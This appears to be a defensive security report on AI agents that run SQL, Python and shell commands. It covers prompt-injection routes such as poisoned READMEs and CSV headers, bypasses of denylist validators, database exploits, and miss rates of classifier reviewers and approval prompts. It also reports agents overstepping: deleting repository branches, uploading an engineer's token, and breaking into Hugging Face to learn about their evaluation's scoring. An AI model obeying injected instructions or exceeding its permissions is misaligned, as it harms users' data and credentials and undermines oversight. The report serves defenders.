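WeKnora's validator was better than Langroid's text patterns at recognising a function however someone wrote it, but it didn't reject parts of a query it failed to recognise. A validator can instead apply an allowlist to every part of a query and reject any kind of expression it has no code to handle. Postgres MCP Pro worked roughly this way and still had a gap, so the approach makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

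### Judging type and judging effect

Langroid and WeKnora both correctly identified the statement as a SELECT. But a statement's type describes only its grammatical form, which often doesn't match what the engine does when it runs the statement.

| Statement | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| List today's orders | SELECT | Reads a table |
| Return the contents of a server file | SELECT | Reads the server's disk |
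| Call a function that exports data to a file | SELECT | Writes to the server's disk |
| Call a report function that also updates a table | SELECT | Changes data |
| Record that a customer opened a message | INSERT | Adds one harmless row |

A SELECT-only rule would pass the first four and reject the fifth.

Checking function names gives a better indication of a query's effects, but a validator outside the database has only the query's text. A report function may also update a table without its name showing this. A query may also read from a view, a stored query that looks like a table, and the view may call functions that don't appear in the model's SQL. To predict every effect, the validator would need to have the definitions of all the functions and views in the database, analyze them, and detect changes to them.

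PostgreSQL checks the role's permission when a query calls a file-reading function, however the call is written, so it doesn't have to predict what the query will do. This is why the advice accompanying the third Langroid report is to inspect the parsed query and also use a role that lacks permission to read server files.

Parsing still helps limit the queries a model can run. A shop assistant may need only totals, averages and date functions, so a validator could allow those and reject every other function call. An analyst would need functions outside that list much sooner. The validator would then either reject legitimate queries or need constant additions, and somebody would have to check each one for side effects.

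### When a restricted role is not enough

A database role limits what an agent can do only if the engine enforces the role's permissions correctly. On November 18, 2026, Zheng Yu of the security company depthfirst published attacks that let someone using an account with very few permissions run code on servers hosting PostgreSQL, MySQL and ClickHouse, an analytics database. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) also reports a separate attack on Oracle's database that needed no account.

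| Engine | Access the attacker needed | Fix released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | An ordinary login that can create temporary objects | November 12 |
| MySQL | Permission to create temporary tables | October 20 |
| ClickHouse | Permission to create temporary tables | Early September |
| Oracle | An exposed web interface, no login | October and November |

These attacks exploit memory errors in the engines, which are written largely in C and C++, rather than the file and program features described above. In those languages, a mistake can let a program write past the end of the space set aside for a value. Antipov (2026) explains in *MySQL ошиблась всего на один байт. Его превратили в полноценный RCE* that MySQL reserved 511 bytes for one value and then accepted one that was a byte longer. The extra byte overwrote neighbouring memory, and Yu built on that to make the server run commands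 of Yu's choosing.

The MySQL account couldn't read any existing tables. The PostgreSQL account was a plain login that relied on PostgreSQL's default permission to create temporary objects. An administrator who limits an agent to three tables may not think to remove that permission.

The database engine enforces the role's limits, but a memory error in the engine can let an attacker take control of it. In the invented shop, an attacker using a role that can read three tables would then have access to all 40, because the engine's operating-system account owns the files that hold them.

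When The Hacker News reported the attacks, nobody had independently reproduced them in full, and there was no sign that anyone had used them against a real target. All the flaws had fixes. Getting such an attack through an agent would be harder than asking it to read a file, because the model would have to pass on long, precise SQL without refusing or altering it, though WeKnora's demonstration suggests that a compliant model can do this.

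PostgreSQL has had other flaws like Yu's. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14680* (2026) describes one, fixed in August 2026, that let any database user run code as the server's operating-system account. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14676* (2026), published the same day, describes another, in an add-on module for version 18, that let a crafted query do the same. The November release, which PostgreSQL (2026) announced on the 12th, fixed 52 security flaws. Le Monde Informatique's *PostgreSQL corrige 52 failles, dont une vieille de 22 ans* (2026) reports that 32 of them have a severity of 8.8. The November release was also the last for PostgreSQL 14, so anyone still using that version will get no fix for the next such flaw.

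A severity score of 8.8 is typical of flaws that give an attacker full control but require a database account first. That requirement is an obstacle when only a company's staff and programs have accounts. A free-text tool weakens it because the agent already has an account and will run SQL for whoever steers the model. Operators of public SQL agents should therefore treat these flaws almost as urgently as ones that need no login.

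Commercial hosting doesn't fully remove the problem either. Companies that run PostgreSQL for their customers normally withhold superuser rights, which blocks the features for reading files and starting programs. But their systems briefly use those rights to perform certain tasks for a customer, and *Breaking the Postgres Superuser Guardrails* (Ince, 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this to open a path to the host machine.

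A restricted role is still the most valuable control in these cases. It would have stopped the program in the first Langroid demonstration, the file reads in the two later ones and the takeover through WeKnora. But depthfirst's work casts doubt on whether the role also protects the machine. Antipov reports that the researchers advise withdrawing unneeded rights to temporary objects, installing fixes, and not relying on minimal permissions alone to protect against memory errors. An operator can also limit what a takeover would expose by running the agent's database on a separate server that holds only the data the agent needs.

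Yu's work also gives a reason to check statement types that has little to do with judging their effects. Blocking a type of statement leaves the attacker less of the engine's code to search for mistakes. The PostgreSQL attack had to create objects before it could trigger the error, and a SELECT-only rule should reject the statements that create them. The August flaw in the add-on module needed only a query, so the same rule might not have helped.

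### Who should restrict the query

Langroid restricts the SQL queries a model can run unless an operator turns the restrictions off. LangChain, the framework used in the Lisbon experiments, makes operators responsible for limiting what the SQL can do. Its classic SQL agent runs whatever the model writes and warns operators to restrict the database role.

Praxen's *LangChain SQL Agent Analysis Report* (2026), which compares the agent's declared rules with its code, found that the ban on changing data existed only in the prompt. The code ran the model's SQL in a transaction that saved any changes, and one of LangChain's own tests showed an update succeeding this way. A setting that appeared to limit the agent to certain tables only hid the others from the list the model saw, so a query that named a hidden table still ran. Another step sent each query to a model to check for mistakes in the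 SQL, but not for forbidden operations.

Praxen rated the missing enforcement as critical but didn't claim it was hidden. The function that creates the agent carries a prominent warning that the agent can run arbitrary SQL, along with instructions for operators to use a read-only role with minimal permissions and to set time limits.

The argument for LangChain's position is that only the database can enforce the restriction reliably. A framework doesn't control which role the operator chooses, and it can't know what every function in the operator's database does. Some applications also need to write data. A filter can do harm if an operator trusts it and leaves the agent connected as a superuser. Langroid's history supports this argument, since two successive versions had a restricted mode that still let an attacker read server files. Following LangChain's warning from the start would have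 protected an operator from those file reads.

The case for Langroid's position is that many operators won't follow a warning. Both the Langroid report and George Chen's report on Postgres MCP Pro describe superuser connections as common. Praxen also notes that LangChain's warning is attached to the function that creates the agent, so a developer who connects the SQL tools directly may never see it. A default restriction protects these people without their having to do anything. Even the flawed Langroid 0.63.0 blocked ordinary deletions and the original route to running programs, both of which LangChain's agent would have passed to the database.

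Comparing Langroid and LangChain by their number of published vulnerabilities would unfairly favour LangChain. The second and third Langroid flaws were classed as vulnerabilities because they bypassed Langroid's promised protection against dangerous queries. LangChain's agent would have run the same queries without any bypass, as its documentation states.

Langroid has the better default, but LangChain is right about which limit is dependable. Framework developers can provide a filter and still tell operators plainly that it is a second line of defence. Praxen's recommendations would move LangChain partway toward this by adding an optional check on statement types and repeating its warning where developers connect the tools directly.

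A framework could also check the agent's database role instead of its queries. When an agent starts, the framework could check whether its PostgreSQL role is a superuser or has permission to read files or run programs, and refuse to continue unless the operator explicitly accepts the risk. This would take a few lines of code and wouldn't depend on how an attacker spells a function's name. It would have caught the superuser connections in both of the Langroid reports that describe their test databases, but it couldn't detect a memory error in the database engine.

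## Flowise and data analysis by model-written Python

The SQL agents in the earlier cases worked on data in databases. Companies also keep a lot of data in spreadsheets and CSV files (plain-text tables, usually with commas between the values), and people want charts and forecasts from it as well as totals. Data-analysis agents often have the model write Python for this work because its pandas library can do most of it in a few lines.

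Suppose an employee of the invented shop uploads a file of 200,000 orders and asks how the average order value changed in each region last year. The file is too long to put in a prompt, and having the model add up the numbers would be slow and error-prone. The application can instead give the model the column names, have it write a short program, and run that program on the whole file.

A Python program can normally open any file, contact any network address and start any program that its operating-system account allows. Python has no equivalent of a database role that can read only one table.

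### LangChain's chains and Vanna's charts

In early 2023, LangChain offered a chain for arithmetic word problems. The model translated each problem into Python, which LangChain ran inside the application, so an attacker could word a problem to make LangChain run the attacker's program (CVE-2023-29374). LangChain's developers replaced Python with numexpr, a library for evaluating numerical formulas. The model was then meant to write only formulas, which are much more limited than Python, but numexpr used Python's own evaluator internally and later needed a fix too.

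Another LangChain chain, PALChain, had the model write whole programs to solve reasoning problems, which exposed applications in the same way (CVE-2023-36258). The developers added a check for dangerous imports and function calls and moved the chain to a package of experimental code. The check missed one of Python's built-in ways to load a module, so they extended it after another report (CVE-2023-44467).

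Vanna is a Python library that turns questions into SQL. After running a query, it could ask the model for code to draw a chart of the results, and it ran that code inside the application. In June 2024 the security company JFrog disclosed that a visitor's question could make the model write other code instead (CVE-2024-5565). A read-only database role would not have prevented this, because the chart code never went to the database. Vanna drew charts by default, so even developers who only wanted text answers could be exposed. Its maintainer responded with a hardening guide that advised developers to run the feature in a sandbox.

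### From a chat question to running code

Flowise is an open-source program for building LLM applications by connecting components, called nodes, into a "chatflow" on a canvas. Its CSV Agent node answered questions about a CSV file. Dre Cura of TrendAI Research found that a chat message could make the node run an attacker's code on the Flowise server (CVE-2026-70477). Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory from Trend Micro's vulnerability disclosure programme, confirms that the attacker didn't need to log in. Corgea's *Flowise* reproduces the longer technical report, which shows how the node handled a question.

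1. Flowise read the CSV file and ran a short Python program of its own to list the column names and the type of data in each.
2. It put that list and the user's question into a prompt and sent the prompt to the model.
3. It took the model's reply as Python code, removing only the formatting around it.
4. A validator compared the code with a denylist of text patterns and rejected it if any pattern matched.
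5. Flowise ran the remaining code in Pyodide, a version of the Python interpreter that works inside JavaScript programs.

OSV's *Flowise* record of an earlier flaw in the node includes the prompt, which contained instructions to write only pandas and numpy operations, a ban on imports and file access, and a warning that a validator would reject anything else. Like the rules in the Lisbon experiments, these instructions were in the same prompt as text from the person they were supposed to restrain.

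Untrusted text could also come from the data. The similar Airtable Agent answered questions about tables in the online service Airtable. According to OSV's *Flowise* record of a flaw in that agent, column names went into the prompt and could contain injected instructions. The CSV Agent built its prompt the same way. If a supplier sent the shop a price list with instructions in a column heading, an employee could trigger them by asking an innocent question about prices.

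Flowise partly limited this route by leaving the rows out of the prompt for writing code, so a malicious product description in a row could not reach the model at that point. In the Airtable Agent, text from a row could reach the model later, when Flowise prompted it to phrase the program's result as an answer, but Flowise didn't run that answer as code. LangChain's pandas agent shows the model the first few rows by default, which helps it write better code but lets any text in those rows influence the code. Some agent designs go further than Flowise and keep all untrusted data away from the model that writes the code.

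Neither Flowise report gives a success rate for prompt injection. The team that found the Airtable flaw tested it with Llama 3.2, a small and relatively old model, and both reports warn that an attacker might need several attempts or a different technique for another model. Flowise made such attempts easier to refine by showing the user why the validator had rejected a program. If a program passed validation but failed to run, the error message included the code.

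Users with an account on the Flowise server could choose which server supplied the model. An attacker with an account could therefore name their own server and have it return a malicious program in place of a model's reply. A stronger model would not have stopped this attack, because no model was involved.

### Why the denylist kept failing

Flowise had already revised its checks before Cura's report. An early version of the denylist was meant to allow only pandas and numpy imports, but its pattern could let another module through alongside them. Version 3.1.0 banned all import statements, and Flowise loaded the two libraries itself. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) dates the report of the earlier CSV flaw to February 26. The report of the new flaw followed on April 23. Cura tested version 3.1.1 and demonstrated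 eight ways to bypass the revised denylist.

A Python program can be dangerous without containing any word on a list of forbidden words. It can assemble a name from smaller pieces while it runs, or give a function a new name and call it by that. Python's objects also hold references to one another, so a program can often start from a harmless value and follow these references to a powerful function. The validator checked only the program's text before it ran, when the forbidden word might not yet exist.

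MITRE's *Flowise* (2026) attributes a separate bypass to a difference in how the validator and Python handled certain Unicode characters. Python converted them to ordinary letters but the validator did not, so the validator missed a forbidden name that Python then used (CVE-2026-70470).

Even if Flowise had fully controlled which names the code could use, the functions it meant to allow would still have been available. Pandas is built to move data between programs, so it can read and write files and fetch data from web addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69256* (2026) describes a pandas function that loads a file format that can run code when opened. OSV's *CVE-2026-73487* (2026) reports that other permitted functions could send a dataset elsewhere, and Rapid7, a security company, adds that ordinary methods for saving a table could write files to the server. An attacker could use these functions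 to steal or plant data with code that resembled normal analysis.

Two further flaws were in code that neither of Flowise's two validators checked, according to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Flowise inserted the uploaded file's contents into the Python program it used to read the columns, and a crafted file could end the data early so that the rest of the file ran as code. A user with permission to edit chatflows could plant such a file, and any visitor's question would then run the code in it. This is the same mistake as in SQL injection, and the attack didn't require a model to write anything malicious.

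A better denylist would have closed some of these gaps, but a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no validator can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would do something such as open a particular file. A validator can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't verify, though it will then reject many harmless ones. Flowise's validator instead accepted every program in which it found nothing suspicious.

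As with SQL functions, a short allowlist suits only narrow tasks. For open-ended work, such as fitting a statistical model or cleaning up inconsistent dates, the developer has to assume that some harmful code will run.

### Pyodide and the service account

Pyodide is Python compiled to WebAssembly, a format that lets web browsers run programs written in many languages. In a web page, Pyodide is fairly well contained because the browser stops the page from freely reading the user's files or starting programs. Flowise instead ran Pyodide in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers and gives it access to files, the network and other programs.

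Pyodide includes a bridge that lets Python code use the JavaScript environment around it. INCIBE explains that Flowise left the default bridge in place, so Python code could call Node.js functions that open files and run operating-system commands. WebAssembly still separated Python's memory from the rest of the server, but this gave little protection against code that could use the bridge.

The attacker's code then had the permissions of Flowise's service account, the operating-system account that ran the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-70477*, an AI-generated summary, lists model API keys, database credentials and users' data among what an attacker could steal. A question about a spreadsheet could therefore give an attacker access to a database that the CSV Agent had no reason to use.

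According to OSV, commands run through a related flaw ran as root, the administrator account, inside the Flowise container. A container around the whole application can protect the rest of the machine, but not the application's own keys from code running inside the same container.

The source code in OSV's record of the earlier flaw also shows that Flowise loaded one copy of Pyodide and reused it for later questions. Variables from one program can remain in that copy when the next program starts. One visitor's code might therefore have been able to read another visitor's data or alter that visitor's analysis, even without the bridge to Node.js. Datadog had found a similar problem with reused connections in Anthropic's PostgreSQL server.

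### Scores, versions and the fix

Published severity scores for CVE-2026-70477 differ. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) attributes a score of 9.8 out of 10 to the Zero Day Initiative. NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026) shows GitHub's score of 9.5 under a newer version of the scoring system, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) gives 9.0 under an older one. The 9.8 is based on the attack being simple to carry out, and the other two on it being complex. The technical report fits the lower scores' assumption better, since an attacker may need several attempts to get the intended output from a model. All three scores count as critical, so the difference shouldn't affect how quickly an operator responds.

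The affected-versions field in MITRE's record of the flaw lists only versions before 3.1.2, but the record's description says that Flowise fixed the flaw in 3.1.3. A scanner that relied on the field alone would wrongly treat 3.1.2 as safe. GitLab correctly lists every version before 3.1.3 as affected.

According to Wiz, Flowise version 3.1.3 removed the CSV Agent, the Airtable Agent, the validator and Pyodide. With this fix, the developers don't have to predict the next bypass, but users lose the feature. Wiz found no confirmed attacks using the flaw, though a working demonstration existed.

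Flowise (2026) announced that it would stop accepting code changes on July 27 and end support on August 31, because developers were turning to coding agents for complex work. To fix any vulnerabilities that researchers find after that, operators have to maintain their own copy of the software or rely on volunteers.

### A separate process without secrets

Flowise, Vanna and the early LangChain chains ran model-written code inside the application. This design is the easiest to build because the code can use data already in memory and return its result directly, but it also exposes the rest of the application to that code. An endless loop may freeze the service for every user, and if an attacker hijacks the code, it may be able to read the application's keys from memory.

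A developer can instead start a separate process for each analysis, give it a copy of the file, and collect only the result. How much this helps depends on what else the new process receives.

| Where the model's code runs | What a hijacked program can reach |
|---|---|
| Inside the application | The application's memory, keys, files and network connections |
| In a separate process with the same account and settings | Usually the same keys, files and network connections |
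| In a separate process with its own account, no secrets and no network | The uploaded file and the result it returns |

The second arrangement can look safer than it is. Applications often store their keys in environment variables, settings that a new process normally inherits from the one that started it. Unless the developer clears these variables, the model's program starts with a copy of the keys. If the program runs under the same account as the application, it may also be able to read the application's configuration files.

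In the third arrangement, the application does not give the restricted process its model key or database password. It runs any necessary database query first, then passes the results to the process as a file. An operating-system sandbox, container or virtual machine can enforce the limits on files and the network, and the application can discard the environment after each question so nothing carries over to the next user. The container around DB-GPT in Wang and colleagues' tests was an outer barrier of this kind.

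The separation adds time to start a new environment and load pandas, requires copying large files, and leaves an extra system to maintain. Developers may therefore make it optional, as Flowise did for a different feature that ran users' own JavaScript. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46442* (2026) explains that Flowise used a sandbox inside its own process unless an operator had set a key for E2B, an outside sandbox service. Users with an account could escape that sandbox and run commands on the server. INCIBE describes the lack of an E2B key as the common case, so most operators apparently had the weaker protection.

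Running the program in a separate process also doesn't protect the data it is given. If the shop provides the full file of 200,000 orders for one customer's analysis, a hijacked program can return all of them as its result without escaping the process. The application has to remove other customers' orders before it passes on the file. It also has to treat the result as untrusted, because a program can return a false total, or text with instructions for the model that writes the final answer. A chart is safer as an image than as a web page, which could run code in the user's browser.

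## Shell commands in coding agents

A coding agent writes, tests and repairs software in a developer's project, usually with a free-text tool like `exec(command)` that passes commands to a shell. It needs more access than an agent that only analyses an uploaded spreadsheet with model-written Python, for which a process with no keys and no network may be enough. A coding agent has to download packages, run tests and publish changes, so developers often run it on their own laptop and under their own account, where all of that already works.

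### What a command inherits

When a shell starts a program, the new process normally runs under the same user account as the shell, receives a copy of its environment variables and can use the same network connections. The operating system checks permissions by account, so it treats an agent's command like one the developer typed. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available in its environment.

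Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of coding agents, reports that an agent's shell commands on a laptop can reach SSH keys (which log in to other machines), cloud credentials, keys for signing code, and the browser tokens that keep a user logged in to websites. On a build server, which tests proposed changes automatically, they can reach the keys for releasing software and sometimes the company's internal network.

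Suppose a developer at the invented shop asks an agent to add a library that prints shipping labels and to get the tests passing.

1. The agent downloads the library and reads its README file, which an attacker has altered.
2. Among the installation notes is an instruction to run a "compatibility check" before the tests.
3. The model takes this for a normal part of the setup and writes a command that runs the check.
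4. The agent passes the command to the shell, which starts the attacker's script under the developer's account.
5. The script sends the developer's cloud credentials to the attacker and prints a message that the check has passed.
6. The agent runs the tests and reports that the library works.

What the script can reach depends on where the shell is running.

| | Ordinary laptop | Restricted container |
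|---|---|---|
| Project files | Read and change | Read and change |
| The developer's other files | Read and change | Absent |
| SSH keys and cloud credentials | Read and use | Absent |
| Environment variables | All that the agent has | Only those set for the container |
| Network | Any address the laptop can reach | Approved addresses only |
| Programs left running | Can persist after the task | End with the container |

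Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents that work much like the setup in the right-hand column. Docker's *Default security posture* says the sandboxes block outgoing connections unless a rule allows the destination. When the Cursor agent runs in one, a proxy on the host machine handles its login, so Docker can keep those credentials out of the sandbox.

Even in the restricted container, the script can read the shop's database password if the project folder contains it. The script can also alter source code that the developer later runs outside the container.

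In its laboratory, Adversa AI carried out a similar attack on Plandex, an open-source coding agent. Adversa AI planted the instructions in a build file, and the agent deleted a set of cloud credentials when it ran the project's tests.

Agents with wide access can also do harm without prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the company's coding agent overstepped while trying to help. In one, it deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and in another it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The evaluation group METR reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to learn about the evaluation's scoring.

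### The GuardFall survey

Many agents check each command before running it. Adversa AI, an AI security company, found a weakness in the check used by Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research. It then surveyed ten more open-source agents, chosen in May 2026 for their GitHub stars and community activity. All ten could run shell commands by default.

The researchers found each agent's command check in its source code and fed test commands directly to the check. These included five classes of disguised command and some openly destructive ones. When a command passed the check, they ran the whole agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and planted instructions in README files, build files, configuration files or MCP server output. A marker file showed whether the command had taken effect.

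A shell rewrites a command before running it, so the text that a denylist filter checks can differ from the command that runs. For example, the shell replaces `~`, the standard abbreviation for a user's home folder, with the full path. Adding more patterns to the denylist doesn't solve this, for much the same reason that SQL denylists kept failing.

Adversa AI reports that 10 of the 11 agents were exploitable, but that figure combines very different designs.

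| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist applied to the original text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly every test command got through |
| Command split into parts, then matched | Cline (optional check), Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
| No check of the text | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Only the user's approval stood in the way |
| Commands run in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host protected unless the user turned the container off |
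| Command interpreted before matching | Continue | None of 21 ran without approval |

Only the five agents in the first two rows had a check that failed in the way the survey is named after. The two container-based agents were safe by default, although Adversa AI says people commonly turn the container off on build servers and laptops.

An attack also worked only if the model wrote the command and nobody reviewed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused direct requests to run a destructive command, but wrote the same command when it appeared to be routine project work. The survey tested only this model live, so its results are little guide to how often other models would comply.

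Continue's check passed because it works out more of what the shell will do before it decides. It splits the command into parts as the shell would and applies the same rules to any nested command. Continue asks the user before running a command that depends on a value the shell has yet to fill in or that passes text to another interpreter. It also blocks a fixed list of plainly destructive commands.

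Adversa AI overstates its case when it calls this the only sound defence for agents that run directly on a developer's machine. The company acknowledges that some forms of command remain unsolved, and 21 test cases can't establish that a check is complete. Continue's command-line version also has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, 18 of 24 harmful commands ran or would have run, though the fixed list still blocked the other six.

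Even perfect interpretation of the agent's command would not have helped much in the shipping-label example, because the harm was in the script that the command ran. The command was undisguised, and a parser can establish only that it runs a script.

### Approval by the user

Continue's check also interrupts developers to confirm many harmless commands, and Adversa AI expects several confirmations in each session. How much protection the check gives depends on whether developers still read the questions.

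Before changing the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands at permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people approve out of habit.

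The testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own files or keys were at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its product. But its data from real use suggests a similar problem, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but it does mean users get very little practice at rejecting them.

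Many users also arrange to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let the company's coding agent, Codex, run any command that started with "python".

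Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland write in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that approvals get harder to judge when an engineer has to switch between prompts from several agents running at once. Even an engineer who reads each prompt carefully may lack the information needed to judge it. In the shipping-label example, the prompt would have shown a command that runs a compatibility check for a library the developer had asked for.

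Approval probably works better for a few large decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. An approval prompt before releasing software or deleting a database could get similar attention if such prompts were rare.

### A second model as reviewer

Coding agents increasingly send commands to a classifier, a second model that decides whether each one may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's explanations. The altered README therefore can't influence the classifier directly, although it can still influence the command that the classifier reviews.

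Anthropic's first published design checks commands with a two-stage classifier. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags a command, the model evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier.

Anthropic has tested auto mode on several sets of commands. The first three results in the table come from the original version and the last two from August 2026.

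| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research | Missed 7% |

In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

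Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which limits how often an attacker can try. At a 7% miss rate, an attacker making three independent attempts would still have about a 20% chance of succeeding at least once.

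Another of Anthropic's results is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks. The evaluation company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts in a browser-based test, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to prevent. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic reviewer. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, not either reviewer, so a determined attacker might do better.

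OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower role than Anthropic's. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox and consults the reviewer only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

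The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped, and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. But Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, because their own testers misled it into approving commands. It also can't catch anything that happens inside the sandbox.

A classifier is a clear improvement for developers who would otherwise approve every command or turn off the prompts. It compares less favourably with careful review of each command, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison's objection to a 99% defence also applies, since the classifiers miss more than 1% in most of these tests.

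### Sandboxes for files, network and credentials

An operating-system sandbox blocks a command, and every program it starts, from accessing anything outside set limits, without having to determine whether the command is dangerous. Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that these limits apply whatever command the model runs, even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. The compatibility check in the example is such a command.

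Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any SSH key it can read, as Anthropic explains in an earlier version of its guide. Without file limits, it could alter system files to regain network access. NVIDIA, whose AI Red Team tests such systems, considers three controls mandatory: restricting outgoing connections, blocking writes outside the project, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. The last control matters because an agent's configuration files can name programs that later run outside the sandbox.

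The network limit is only as strict as its list of approved sites. OpenAI says its internal policy lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Anthropic warns that approving a broad site such as github.com can let data get out.

By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the project and a few other folders, but it can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. The user has to list the files and environment variables to protect. Claude Code can also give a command a placeholder, which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces with the real key in requests to approved sites, so the command can use the key without holding it.

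OpenAI's cloud version of Codex takes a simpler approach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the secrets a user configures are available during environment setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts work. This protects the secrets from a hijacked agent, but the agent can't do any task that needs them.

A sandbox may also cover only part of what an agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands but not to MCP servers on the same machine, which run with the user's full access. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can make it refuse to start in that case, or run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine.

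Adversa AI objects that a container only changes where an attack does damage, because a developer's real project and credentials may already be inside it. That is a good reason to choose carefully what goes into the container, but a weaker argument against using one, since the shipping-label script can't steal cloud credentials that nobody copied in.

### Defaults in major coding agents

Vendors combine these controls differently. The table shows the defaults for agents that run on a developer's own machine. The defaults for Claude Code and Cursor come from documentation published in the second half of 2026, and those for Codex come from documentation published in June 2026.

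| Agent | Who reviews risky commands | Sandbox for commands | Network access for commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier | Off | No operating-system limit |
| Cursor | Classifier | On where possible | Common development sites |
| Codex | User | On | Off |

The Claude Code row describes interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Automated runs start in manual mode, and Anthropic says Claude Code then denies any call that needs approval unless a developer has arranged approval in advance. This default is safer than the automatic approval that Adversa AI found to be common on build servers.

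Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends the Auto-review setting for most people. Commands on the user's allowlist run immediately, others run in a sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest. By default, the agent can read files outside the project without asking. In October 2026, Cursor added an option to restrict this.

In the shipping-label example, if Claude Code's classifier allowed the command, the script would have everything in the laptop column of the earlier table. In Codex, the script could not send the credentials over the network unless the user approved a connection. In Cursor's sandbox, it could contact only the approved development sites, and the classifier would review any attempt to run it outside the sandbox.

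The code editor Zed now also runs its agent's terminal in a sandbox by default. Zed's standard rules forbid the agent from making network requests or writing outside the project.

### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can also stop legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 12 coding agents, using the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, the agents could reach only approved network addresses, could write only to a few folders and could not use administrator rights.

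At that level, every agent's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points despite having the smallest rise in cost. The table shows each agent's success rate and the cost of one run through all 89 tasks at each level.

| Restrictions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 |
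|---|---|---|
| None, with administrator rights | 71.9%, $13 | 82.0%, $46 |
| No administrator rights | 56.6%, $14 | 73.0%, $82 |
| Strictest level | 53.9%, $15 | 74.9%, $123 |

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success for these two agents. Limiting file and network access then lowered Luna's success rate by another 2.7 points, while Grok 4.5 succeeded in about five more attempts out of 267. A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under an ordinary account, so a sandbox there may reduce success by less than the headline figures. Grok's bill, however, rose sharply at both steps.

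The benchmark may overstate the losses in other ways. Seven of the 89 tasks require something that the strictest level forbids, which alone could account for up to 7.9 points. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions, so they discovered them only when commands failed.

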